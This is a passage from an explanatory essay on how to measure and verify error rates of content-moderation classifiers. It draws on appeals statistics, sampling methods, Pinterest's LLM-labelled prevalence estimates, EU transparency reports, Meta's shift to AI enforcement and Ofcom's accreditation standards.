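| Random samples | Misses that nobody reported, and how common they are | Very rare harms, unless the sample is huge |
| Breakdowns by group or language | Errors that an average hides | Differences between groups the company does not record |
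| Outside audits | Mistakes that the company's own staff share | Anything the auditor cannot get access to |
| Press investigations | Problems that insiders know about | How common the problems are |

### What complaints can prove

Appeals are a poor guide to the error rate. Suppose 10% of removals are wrong in each of two languages, but speakers of one language contest 50% of the wrongful removals and speakers of the other contest 5%. The platform will get ten times as many justified appeals per removal in the first language, despite the equal error rates.

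Appeals can still prove that at least a certain number of removals were wrong, even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, gives the example of a platform that declares that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, removes 1,000,000 items, and then reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. The platform has then admitted that at least 4.7% of its removals were wrong, so it has missed its target.

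Some reversals may be goodwill gestures or rest on new evidence. If ε is the share of reversals that were not real admissions of error, R the number of reversals and D the number of removals:

share of removals that were wrong ≥ (1 − ε) × R / D

In the example, the conclusion holds unless ε is at least 36.2%.

User reports set a similar upper limit on recall. If the same platform removed 140,000 more items only after users reported them, its recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or about 88%, even if all the original removals were right. True recall may be much lower, as in the earlier example of blunt and veiled threats.

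These checks can show that a system is bad, but passing them doesn't prove that it is good, because a low number of reversals may mean that the platform makes few mistakes, that few people appeal, or that it refuses most appeals. A company can also fail a check because it counted carelessly. If the 47,000 include posts that it restored in bulk after a software fault, or posts from an earlier period, it may have met its target after all. Agarwal and colleagues think this kind of mismatch is the most likely explanation for a failed check, so a company should rule it out first.

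Platforms admit many errors when users appeal. According to European Commission figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms overturned about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Independent dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Platforms therefore seem to reject many appeals they should grant, though people who take a dispute to these bodies probably have stronger cases than most.

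### What a second reviewer can add

A company can have a second person judge the same post without seeing the first decision. This catches slips, and if the two reviewers make independent errors, it also gives an estimate of what both of them missed:

estimated total = (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both

Suppose a batch of posts contains 80 blunt threats and 20 veiled ones. Each reviewer finds 72 of the blunt threats and none of the veiled ones, and they have about 65 in common. The formula multiplies the two reviewers' counts and divides by the overlap, which gives an estimated total of 72 × 72 / 64.8 = 80 threats. This correctly includes the blunt threats that both reviewers missed but leaves out all 20 veiled ones, because neither reviewer could recognise them. Agarwal and colleagues reject using this method to combine audits with appeals on similar grounds,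 because an obviously wrong removal is more likely to turn up in both.

A company might also compare its appeals with its audit, and investigate if it has reversed more removals on appeal than the audit's upper estimate of wrongful removals. This can expose errors in the audit, but it can't detect a bad classifier, because if the classifier gets worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, the upper estimate rises too and the comparison wouldn't trigger an investigation.

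### Sampling what the system left alone

To count misses, someone has to draw a random sample of unflagged items and judge them. For rare harms, this takes a lot of reading. The platform in the first example received 1,000,000 items a day and left 989,110 of them unflagged, including 100 harmful ones. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged items would contain one harmful item on average, and about 36% of such samples would contain none.

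If reviewers find no harmful items in a sample of n, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3 / n. Here that limit is 0.03%, or about 297 misses a day. With 900 items detected, the platform would know only that its recall was between 75% and 100%. To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, reviewers would need to find about 96 harmful items ((1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96), and they would have to read nearly everything to do so.

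A platform can reduce the work by sampling suspicious posts more heavily and then correcting for having done so. If π is an item's chance of selection, each harmful item in the sample stands for 1 / π items:

estimated number of misses = sum of 1 / π over the harmful items in the sample

Suppose 50,000 of the unflagged items have middling scores and contain 80 of the misses, while the other 939,110 have low scores and contain 20. Reviewers read one in ten of the first group and one in 200 of the second, about 9,700 items in total. They find about eight harmful items in the first group, each of which counts as ten. They usually find none in the second group, so they estimate about 80 misses overall. About one time in ten, they find one there, which counts as 200, raising the estimate to about 280.

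Over many samples, the estimates average to the correct figure of 100, but a single day's estimate can be far off. Veiled threats are especially hard to count this way because a classifier tends to score them low, so they rarely enter the sample and have a very large weight when they do.

### Correcting for an imperfect labeller

The sample also needs someone to label it, and the labeller makes mistakes too. Let t be the true rate of harm, r the labeller's recall and f its false-alarm rate. The observed rate q combines the harmful items the labeller recognises with the harmless ones it gets wrong:

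q = r × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives:

true rate = (q − f) / (r − f)

If the labeller marks 0.5% of items as harmful, and has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the true rate of harmful items is 0.2% / 89.7%, or about 0.22%. The observed rate is more than twice the true rate, even though the labeller correctly labels 99.7% of harmless items.

The correction depends heavily on f. The corrected rate would be 0.11% if f were 0.4%, and 0.33% if f were 0.2%. An error in recall matters less. If recall were 70% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be 0.29%.

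People have to check many posts to measure f, the share of harmless posts the labeller wrongly flags, accurately. If the labeller wrongly flags three out of 1,000 posts known to be harmless, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%. The upper part of that range would make the corrected rate negative. To estimate f to within 0.03 percentage points, people would have to check about 128,000 harmless posts.

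It is often cheaper to have experts check every post the labeller called harmful. In a sample of 100,000 posts, they would check 500 and find about 200 harmful, or 0.2% of the sample. Dividing 0.2% by the recall of 90% gives the same true rate of 0.22% without using f. The platform still has to estimate recall, though, which again means looking for harmful posts among those the labeller called harmless.

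### How Pinterest measures prevalence every day

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run for over a year. An item's chance of being sampled depends on its views that day multiplied by a risk score from the company's enforcement models. A language model that handles images and text labels the sampled items against a written policy. To calculate the share, the system weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection.

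The language model labels items about 15 times faster than people working alone, at less than a tenth of the cost. Sampling with risk scores made the share of violating items in the sample six to eleven times as high as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, using the scores narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, roughly equivalent to labelling 3.4 times as many items. But relying on the scores too much, by raising them to the fourth power, made the interval 2.9 times as wide because a few items with enormous weights dominated the estimate.

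For three representative policies, Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day and can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the usual level. Its estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a company that relied on reports would have reached different conclusions about which problems were growing.

Before Pinterest uses the language model for a policy, it compares the model's labels with experts' labels and with a majority vote of three people. A majority vote of three language models came within 1.8 points of a single trained reviewer in one policy area and within 0.6 points in another on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Individual models varied more, and in one area their recall ranged from 14 points below the reviewer's to 4 points above. Switching models could therefore change the measured prevalence even if nothing on the platform had changed,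 which is why Pinterest tests each new version.

A human majority is not always a good standard for judging a model. It will usually mistake "Love the new curtains" for a compliment, and a model that makes the same mistake would pass. Experts' labels are a better test for such messages if the experts know what to look for.

Pinterest normally uses the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when labelling errors become large enough to distort the trend, for instance when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. Before trusting a sudden rise, it relabels the same items and has experts review the ones that affect the estimate most. Outsiders can check the method but not the results, because the company keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential.

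Pinterest keeps the labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules. If one model did both jobs, it would remove every violation it recognised and then find almost none in the sample, even if it had missed many. Separate models also keep the estimates comparable when Pinterest changes its removal thresholds. They can still miss the same kinds of violation, particularly if both depend on the same reviewers' interpretation of the policy.

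Pinterest doesn't act on the labels from its sample either. That is reasonable for most violations, but it would be hard to defend if the sample contained a credible threat to someone's life. A platform could record the label first and then pass the post to a reviewer, which would leave that day's estimate unchanged and might get help to the person in danger.

### Looking at one group at a time

An overall rate can hide a serious failure in one language or group, such as the low recall of OpenAI's classifier on images tagged as Black. Pinterest can break down a single daily sample in many ways, because it stores each item's views by country and by the part of the site where people saw it.

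Harm in small groups is still hard to measure. If a language accounts for 1% of views, a sample of 50,000 items drawn in proportion to views will contain about 500 in that language. At a prevalence of 0.2%, about one of those will be harmful. To learn much about harm in that language, the platform would have to sample more of it.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms about the system itself. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly indicating a problem, 20 independent tests have a 39.7% chance of at least one false alarm. A company should therefore repeat the test on a new sample before acting on a surprising result, and should repeat it quickly if the result concerns missed threats.

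### When staff see a score that looks wrong

People who use a system may correct some of its mistakes before anyone has measured them. After Allegheny County introduced its screening tool for child protection referrals in 2016, a technical fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so call screeners sometimes saw the wrong risk score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones and looked at what the screeners did. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

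If a child's score for placement outside the home was 18 or higher, the software marked the referral for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Screeners sent 66% of the marked referrals for investigation, but only 57% of those that the software had marked by mistake.

They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The investigations tended to support these decisions. The county opened a case for more than half of the investigated referrals whose scores were too low, and for 15% of the others in that range.

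The screeners had listened to the call and could look up the family's records, including facts the software had wrongly read as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. A platform reviewer who sees only a short comment and a score has much less information.

This is encouraging evidence for human review, but the protection was partial. More than half of the referrals that the software had wrongly marked still went to investigation, and screeners closed about four in ten of the middle-range referrals whose scores were too low. The study does not show how many of these decisions were mistakes, because the recalculated score is still only a prediction, though a better one, and screeners sometimes have good reasons to depart from it.

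A screener can also correct one case without realising that the same fault affects hundreds of others. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have found the fault if the tool had shown the facts behind each score, but they might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records. An organisation can look for such faults more directly by regularly recalculating a sample of past scores and checking where staff most often disagree with the software.

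### The leaked figure on Arabic posts

A leaked internal Facebook report found that moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time, according to *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story published by MPR News. The report was among the documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. News organisations obtained redacted copies. ISD, a research organisation that helped Politico review some of the documents, dates them to late 2020.

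Later accounts disagree about whether moderators or algorithms made these mistakes. MultiLingual's *Facebook linguistic gaps allow hate speech to spread, don’t match demographic realities* relays a Politico report that also blamed moderators, whereas EFF attributed the 77% to Facebook's algorithms in July 2026. The Associated Press and Politico worked from the documents, so their version is probably safer. But the documents also described problems with automated filters that produced many false positives, so moderators and filters may both have contributed.

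If the software made the mistakes, Facebook could raise its threshold or retrain it on moderators' decisions. But if the moderators made them, retraining on their decisions would teach the software to repeat them.

It is also unclear what the 77% is a share of. It is probably the share of posts flagged as terrorist content that were inoffensive, which would mean a precision of 23%. Taken literally, the figure would mean that Facebook treated more than three-quarters of all harmless Arabic posts as terrorism, which its users would almost certainly have noticed. A similar figure for appeals is easier to interpret. According to Facebook's documents, the company had erred in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed.

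The leak also revealed why the system missed some harmful posts, which appeals could never have shown. For example, Facebook had no bank of hate-speech terms for Afghanistan, so it could not build filters to catch the worst posts there.

Outside researchers later found further evidence of wrongful removals. The University of Edinburgh's *Walid Magdy finds that deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict broke* (2025) describes an analysis of almost 450 deleted Arabic posts about the 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine, which found that more than half should have stayed up. The result supports the leaked documents, but a study of deleted posts can't show how much incitement Facebook missed. It was also published four years after the conflict.

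Press reports can reveal errors much faster. *AI social media content moderation. What could possibly go wrong?* (WorldbyStorm, 2026) quotes a Guardian story from 25 November 2026 in which Meta employees said that replacing human moderators with AI was causing mistakes. Employees are well placed to notice a new problem, but their accounts can't show whether the new system makes more mistakes than the old one. Meta could find out by running both on the same random sample.

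### What Europe makes platforms disclose

The Digital Services Act requires platforms that use automated moderation to publish indicators of its accuracy and "the possible rate of error". Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. Since July 2025, a standard template has also included fields for precision and recall and for an explanation of how the platform calculated them.

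Earlier reports were hard to compare. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that many platforms did not explain their methods clearly and that the reports were structured inconsistently. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports under the new template, which eight large platforms published for the second half of 2025.

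Their results make it possible to check whether the platforms measured the same thing. If all three figures come from the same set of items, they determine what share of that set was violating:

violating share = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The last column below applies this formula to the platforms' figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share |
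|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145%, which is impossible |

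Snapchat's figures cannot all describe the same set of items, though they could be averages of separate results. TikTok reported recall of 93.8% and Facebook 52%, but their tests may have differed. If 96% of the items in TikTok's test were violations, TikTok probably tested its software mostly on posts that someone had already found, while Facebook may have used a harder and more realistic test. YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its software missed almost every violation in users' content, yet its accuracy is nearly 99% because almost everything in the set was harmless.

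The rules are part of the problem. Under the template, platforms report recall "for automatically removed content", but removed posts include no misses, so each platform has to decide which misses to count. The Act also doesn't define accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could calculate it as the share of decisions that it did not overturn on appeal. If 100,000 of 1,000,000 removals were wrong and the platform reversed 20,000, it could report 98% accuracy when its precision was 90%. Rejecting more appeals would raise the reported figure.

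The language breakdowns were incomplete too. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Country figures can hide a failure in a minority language, which a language breakdown should reveal.

Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with the EU's public database of moderation decisions. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, but the database listed only 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. The data can't show whether the reports or the database are wrong. Trujillo and colleagues advise caution in comparing platforms, but their evidence supports the stronger conclusion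 that ranking platforms by these error rates would be meaningless.

### Proposals for better checks and what they would cost

Some of these problems would be easy to fix. Trujillo and colleagues want clearer definitions and software that rejects reports that do not follow the template. The same software could apply the formula above and reject figures like Snapchat's. Platforms would then have to explain where their numbers came from, though the numbers could still be false.

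Civil-society groups ask for more than consistent reports. New America's *Promoting Greater Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency Around Algorithmic Decision-Making in Content Moderation* calls on companies to disclose more about their tools' accuracy. EFF wants humans to decide all appeals. It also wants companies to audit outside vendors and to check their systems regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data.

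Having people decide appeals would require relatively few staff. The 165 million contested decisions in the EU come to about 226,000 a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 940 people working eight-hour shifts, across all the platforms combined. Careful decisions would take longer, and the work can distress the people who do it. EFF itself says that a main benefit of automation is to spare moderators from viewing horrific material. Human review of appeals would also not find harms the system missed.

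Bias audits would need far more labels. If 0.1% of posts break a policy, estimating that rate to within 20% of its true value takes a simple random sample of about 96,000 posts. Auditing a single policy in 24 languages would take about 2.3 million labels. Weighted sampling and language models can reduce the cost, but the models often do worst in the languages where an audit matters most. EFF cites research that found errors in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, caused partly by companies hiring few annotators who speak these languages. Auditors would have to hire those speakers first, and that is probably the best use of the money.

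Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms also declare in advance how many errors they will accept. The Act currently makes them report an error rate but not a target, so no published figure counts as a failure. With a target, outsiders could use the number of successful appeals to show that a platform had missed it. A company would have reason to choose a target it could not miss. Agarwal and colleagues would require it to publish the one it uses internally, but outsiders could not easily tell whether it had.

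## Why good performance is hard to show before use

Most methods of finding errors work only once a system is running, when its misses may already have hurt people. Companies therefore test classifiers before launch. This works fairly well for common harms such as spam, but a classifier for the most serious harms can pass every test its developers run and still miss many cases in use.

### How many harmful examples a test needs

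If a new classifier flags every one of n real threats in a test, developers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3 / n. This is because a classifier with a miss rate of m has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of flagging all n threats, and that chance falls to 5% when m is about 3 / n. The same limit applies when reviewers find nothing harmful in a random sample of n items.

If a system catches all 30 threats in a test, its miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the developers would need to test it on 299 threats without a miss. If one post in 10,000 is a threat, they would have to label about 3 million random posts to find that many. At 30 seconds a post, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 people working full-time for a year.

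Even a good classifier will often fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of catching all 299 threats. If the developers decide in advance to allow one miss, they need 473 threats.

False alarms are far easier to measure than missed threats, because nearly every post is harmless. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless posts, its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1%. A company can therefore have good evidence before launch of how often a classifier will flag harmless posts, but almost none of how many threats it will miss.

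Developers can avoid most of the labelling by testing the system on 300 threats from an archive of past cases, but the result then applies only to the kinds of threat in the archive. If those kinds make up 70% of real threats and the system misses none of the 300, the test puts its miss rate below 1% for those kinds but doesn't measure it for the other 30%. The miss rate across all threats could be as high as 31%.

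The examples also have to be independent. Three hundred abuse images from 30 series of photographs may provide little more evidence than 30 separate examples, since a classifier that recognises one image in a series will probably recognise the rest. If the company wants to make the same claim about each of 24 languages, it needs 299 threats in each language.

### When live cases differ from test cases

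Suppose a classifier finds 98% of threats in English and 60% of those in other languages. If 5% of the threats in the test are in other languages, its measured recall is 96%. On a platform where 40% of threats are in other languages, the same classifier's recall is 83%.

Hospitals had this problem with the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, designed it to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured 63%, where chance would give 50%.

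At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, which is the benefit a hospital would want from it. But to catch them, staff would have had to respond to 6,971 alerts, or 38 per patient.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. That is reasonable advice, but it means a hospital can't rely on the developer's figures. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended training it on each hospital's own patients.

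Local training doesn't solve a second problem, which is that a test can include scores from after people have begun to suspect the danger. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the model did about as well as chance when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill seems to have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A platform could make the same mistake if it tests a threat classifier on posts that users have already reported and includes the number of reports or the alarmed replies in the classifier's input. The classifier would do well in the test but much worse on posts that nobody has reacted to.

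Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation, but a correction for bias failed in live use. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data to reduce the gap. In a live pilot in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it.

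One likely reason is that the developers had worked with past investigations, which covered people caseworkers had chosen to investigate. A correction that balances results for those people may not do the same for new applicants. Chance may also have played a part. If a model wrongly flags 30% of 200 honest applicants in one group and 20% of 200 in another, the margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 8 points either way. A pilot large enough to test a model's overall accuracy can therefore be too small to test its fairness.

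### When people look for a way round

The people a classifier is meant to catch may try to evade it. A test includes each threat once, but a sender whose message disappears can reword it and send it again. If the classifier catches each version 80% of the time, independently, the sender has an 89% chance of getting at least one of ten versions through. Even if it catches 99%, the chance is about 10%.

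Real attempts aren't independent of each other, and a ban after the second attempt would stop many people. A victim's protection therefore depends on both recall and how the company responds to repeated attempts, but an ordinary test measures only recall.

Developers can ask testers to attack the classifier before launch. This finds the tricks that testers think of, but offenders have more time and will invent others. Britain's National Crime Agency asked that approved tools be able to adapt when offenders change their methods, according to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026). (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.)

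### When the right answers are in dispute

If 3% of the reference answers in a test are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to make errors on 3% of the items. Adding more examples doesn't help, because the same share of their reference answers will be wrong.

For some grave harms, there is no agreed correct answer to test a system against. Google told Ofcom that companies and countries define terrorism content differently, and Ofcom accepts that identifying it can require careful judgments about context. Another respondent noted that a classifier built to detect sexual extortion may label an attempt to solicit abuse images as "benign". Whether that is an error depends on which harms the company expected the classifier to detect.

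If test designers drop the examples on which experts disagree, their results will look better than they should. Suppose a classifier finds 99% of clear threats and 40% of disputed ones, and a fifth of all threats are disputed. Its recall is 87% on all threats but rises to 99% if the disputed ones are dropped. It is better to report the two groups separately, because remarks like "Love the new curtains" will fall into the disputed group.

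### When reviewers see the score

Most tests measure the classifier alone, but on a platform a reviewer may see its score before deciding. Suppose reviewers who see no scores recognise 80% of threats of every kind. With scores, they recognise 95% of the threats with high scores but only 40% of those with low scores, because they skim those. If 30% of threats get low scores, the reviewers find 78.5% overall, almost the same as before. But they now find only half as many of the threats that the classifier misjudged, which are the ones that most need human review.

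Giving staff a risk score can also improve outcomes. In a randomised trial in American child protection, Grimon and Mills varied whether staff had a risk score when deciding which referrals to investigate. When staff had the score, fewer children later went to hospital with injuries. The staff did not just investigate the children with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggested that a quick summary of the risk let them concentrate on other details of the allegation.

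No test of the score's accuracy could have revealed this, because the benefit came from how people used the score. The times when staff had the score were chosen at random, so differences between families are unlikely to explain the result. The result may not apply to a platform reviewer who has half a minute to judge a post and no colleagues to discuss it with. The trial does show that an organisation can test a triage score in the field and measure injuries to children rather than agreement with a label.

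### Meta's move to newer AI systems

In 2026 Meta began moving content enforcement to more advanced AI systems. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), it promised to switch only once the technology had "consistently performed better than our existing systems in all of our tests". It said it would compare the systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. People would still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and handle legally required reports to the police.

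Meta also gave some early results:

- One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which any review team had caught.
- Another found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.
- User reports of accounts impersonating well-known people fell by 80%.

The solicitation result is the most useful because it covers both kinds of error. The figure of 5,000 attempts can't show recall without an estimate of the total number, and reports of impersonation could fall partly because the remaining impostors are more convincing. The three results measure different things, as did the figures from the companies that first tried OpenAI's image classifier, and none of the three concerns threats of violence.

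In November Meta gave broader figures, telling the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reported this statement alongside accounts from Meta employees, one of whom called the situation "a mess". The employees said the systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often took down posts that should have stayed up.

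Both accounts could be true. The following figures are invented, but they match Meta's averages.

| | Violations found by humans | Found by new system | Humans' mistakes | New system's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 6,000 | 6,800 | 600 | 400 |
| Sexual solicitation | 3,900 | 4,160 | 350 | 320 |
| Threats | 100 | 40 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 870 |

The new system finds 10% more violations than the reviewers did and makes 13% fewer mistakes, but it finds 60% fewer threats and makes three times as many mistakes about them. Threats are so rare that they barely affect the totals. With these figures, the new system prevents less harm than the reviewers did if a threat counts more than about 18 times as much as any other violation.

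Meta's condition would guard against this if one of its tests covered threats alone and had enough examples. If the tests combine categories or languages, a system can pass all of them and still get worse at finding threats. Meta's post doesn't list the tests.

The condition is also hard to meet honestly. A new system that has a 90% chance of winning each of 20 independent tests will win all 20 only about 12% of the time. A company that wants to switch therefore has a reason to run a few broad tests instead of many narrow ones. A better condition would require a clear improvement overall and, for each grave harm, good evidence that the new system is not appreciably worse.

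Each language also needs separate testing. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier technology covered about 80 languages. Covering a language means only that the system can process it. The system may still misread threats in that language, which is the kind of mistake the employees report.

Employees whose colleagues are losing their jobs may notice the new system's failures more than its successes. But they also say that some teams have been cut to two-thirds or even half of their former staff, and that users have a harder time getting mistakes fixed. A comparison of AI and human decisions would miss this. If the new system makes 13% fewer mistakes but the remaining staff correct half as large a share of them, more mistakes can go uncorrected. For example, correcting 40% of 1,000 mistakes would leave 600, while correcting 20% of 870 would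 leave 696.

A former Meta trainer had made a similar argument in September, saying that human reviewers remain essential (Burne, 2026, *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*).

### What Ofcom accepts as evidence

A regulator has to decide how much proof to demand before it makes a company use a detection tool. In Britain, Ofcom can order a particular company to use a tool against terrorism content or child sexual abuse, and for child sexual abuse the order can cover private messages. Before it can do so, Ofcom or a body it appoints must accredit the tool against minimum standards of accuracy, which the government sets on Ofcom's advice.

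In December 2024 Ofcom proposed to audit the evidence that developers submit. It also considered a further stage of independent testing, in which all tools of the same kind would be tested on the same data. In May 2026 it advised the government to rely on the audit alone. Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing for now, for legal, technical and financial reasons, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

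In Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), the consultancy PUBLIC estimated that the scheme would cost between £1.2 million and £9.3 million to set up with independent testing, compared with £233,000 to £1.8 million for the audit alone. PUBLIC expected 40 to 80 applicants in each accreditation period, so the extra set-up cost would be roughly £12,000 to £190,000 per applicant. That seems a modest price for checking software that a regulator may order a company to run on millions of people's messages.

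The law is a more serious obstacle, because few organisations may hold child abuse images, even for testing, and those that do must have secure premises, strict controls and formal agreements. Ofcom also worried that testing would deter developers from applying, since accreditation is voluntary. If only two companies entered a demanding test, Ofcom would have little to choose from.

Dropping independent testing also removed the numerical thresholds for accuracy that Ofcom had planned to calculate as part of it. Under the draft standards that Ofcom published with its advice, assessors instead grade each of the developer's answers. Robust and comprehensive evidence earns five points, evidence with notable limitations earns one, and missing or misleading evidence earns none. The assessors then convert the points to scores out of 100. A tool needs at least:

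- 80 for its performance metrics;
- 40 for each other objective, such as the quality of its datasets;
- 60 for each of four principles, namely technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability;
- 60 overall.

A score of 80 is a grade for the evidence, not a sign that the tool is right 80% of the time. The draft sets no maximum error rate. A developer with thorough evidence of 60% recall could outscore one with patchy evidence of 95% recall, provided it could also show that the tool was suitable for its intended use.

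Some of the pass marks are less demanding than they look. If an objective had four questions, one strong answer and three weak ones would earn 8 points out of 20, which is exactly the 40 percent needed to pass. The overall pass mark adds no further requirement, because it applies to a weighted average of four scores that must each reach 60 percent anyway.

The draft requires every developer to test for false positives, which matter a great deal when software scans private messages, but leaves the other measures to the developer's judgment. It also sets no minimum number of harmful examples, so a developer could claim "no misses" after testing 30 images or 30,000, and the assessors would have to notice how many were used.

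The National Crime Agency wanted tests to have explicit proportions of harmful and harmless items. It also said that testing every tool on the same data, including real abuse images, could build trust. Ofcom replied that even if it named the data, it would have "no straightforward way to know" whether developers had run the tests honestly. This is a good reason not to prescribe data for tests that developers run themselves. But the audit relies on those same tests, so it has the same weakness, which an independent tester would remove.

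X asked for tools to be evaluated continuously on X itself rather than on hypothetical services. Ofcom answered that when it accredits a tool, it doesn't yet know which platform might have to use it. Before ordering a platform to use a tool, Ofcom will consider whether to have it independently tested for compatibility with that platform. Ofcom must also get a report from an outside expert and weigh matters such as the severity of the harm and the risk to free expression.

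Ofcom's reasoning is sound up to a point. The Epic model's results at Michigan suggest that a test on one common dataset would have been a poor guide to a tool's accuracy on X. The later test on the platform is therefore essential, but Ofcom has promised only to consider it.

PUBLIC mentions a proposal for accreditation to last four years. Offenders may learn to evade a tool in that time if it isn't updated, but an update may make it behave differently from the version that assessors approved. Ofcom has put off deciding how updates will affect accreditation.

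Most of the public response concerned the risks that scanning tools create, including the danger of undermining encryption. Of more than 800 replies to the consultation, 782 came through a campaign by the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, according to Digital Policy Alert. The campaign argued that Ofcom should assess those risks, and Ofcom intends to weigh them when it considers an order against a particular company.

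The government published the final text of *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool by mid-November.

### Ofcom's November decisions on proactive technology

Ofcom can also recommend technology to many companies at once through its codes of practice, without accrediting a particular product. On 16 November 2026 it decided that certain providers should use proactive technology, software that searches for harmful content without waiting for a report, to find child abuse images that nobody has identified before. It also recommended hash matching for terrorism content. Martin reported that the requirement to look for new abuse images covers only publicly shared content, and that the rules would take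 effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

In June 2025 Ofcom proposed to go further, with automated tools for harms such as fraud and illegal suicide content. It has now dropped the plan for fraud. Ofcom said it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect child abuse images. It will consult next spring on using proactive technology for a broader range of harms.

This caution is understandable, since a weak fraud detector on every large platform could block many honest sellers. But demanding proof also affects which harms come first. Developers can test image classifiers against archives of confirmed cases, and people largely agree on what the images show. Fraud, grooming and threats depend on context and have no comparable archive. Requiring strong evidence will therefore prioritise the harms that are easiest to test for, which may not be the most damaging.

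Ofcom could reduce this effect by asking for less proof when the consequence of a flag is mild. A tool that is too unreliable to remove posts may still be good enough to choose which ones a person reviews. Companies could also collect evidence about the tool from those reviews.

Good performance is harder to show in encrypted chats. Campaigners wanted companies to scan images on users' devices before encryption, but Ofcom said it has no power under the Act to regulate devices. Its revised guidance instead allows a platform to judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms backed by a police report. Ofcom acknowledged that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". This method is also almost impossible to test for misses, because the platform can't read the messages in the groups it leaves alone.

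### Trying a new system on live posts

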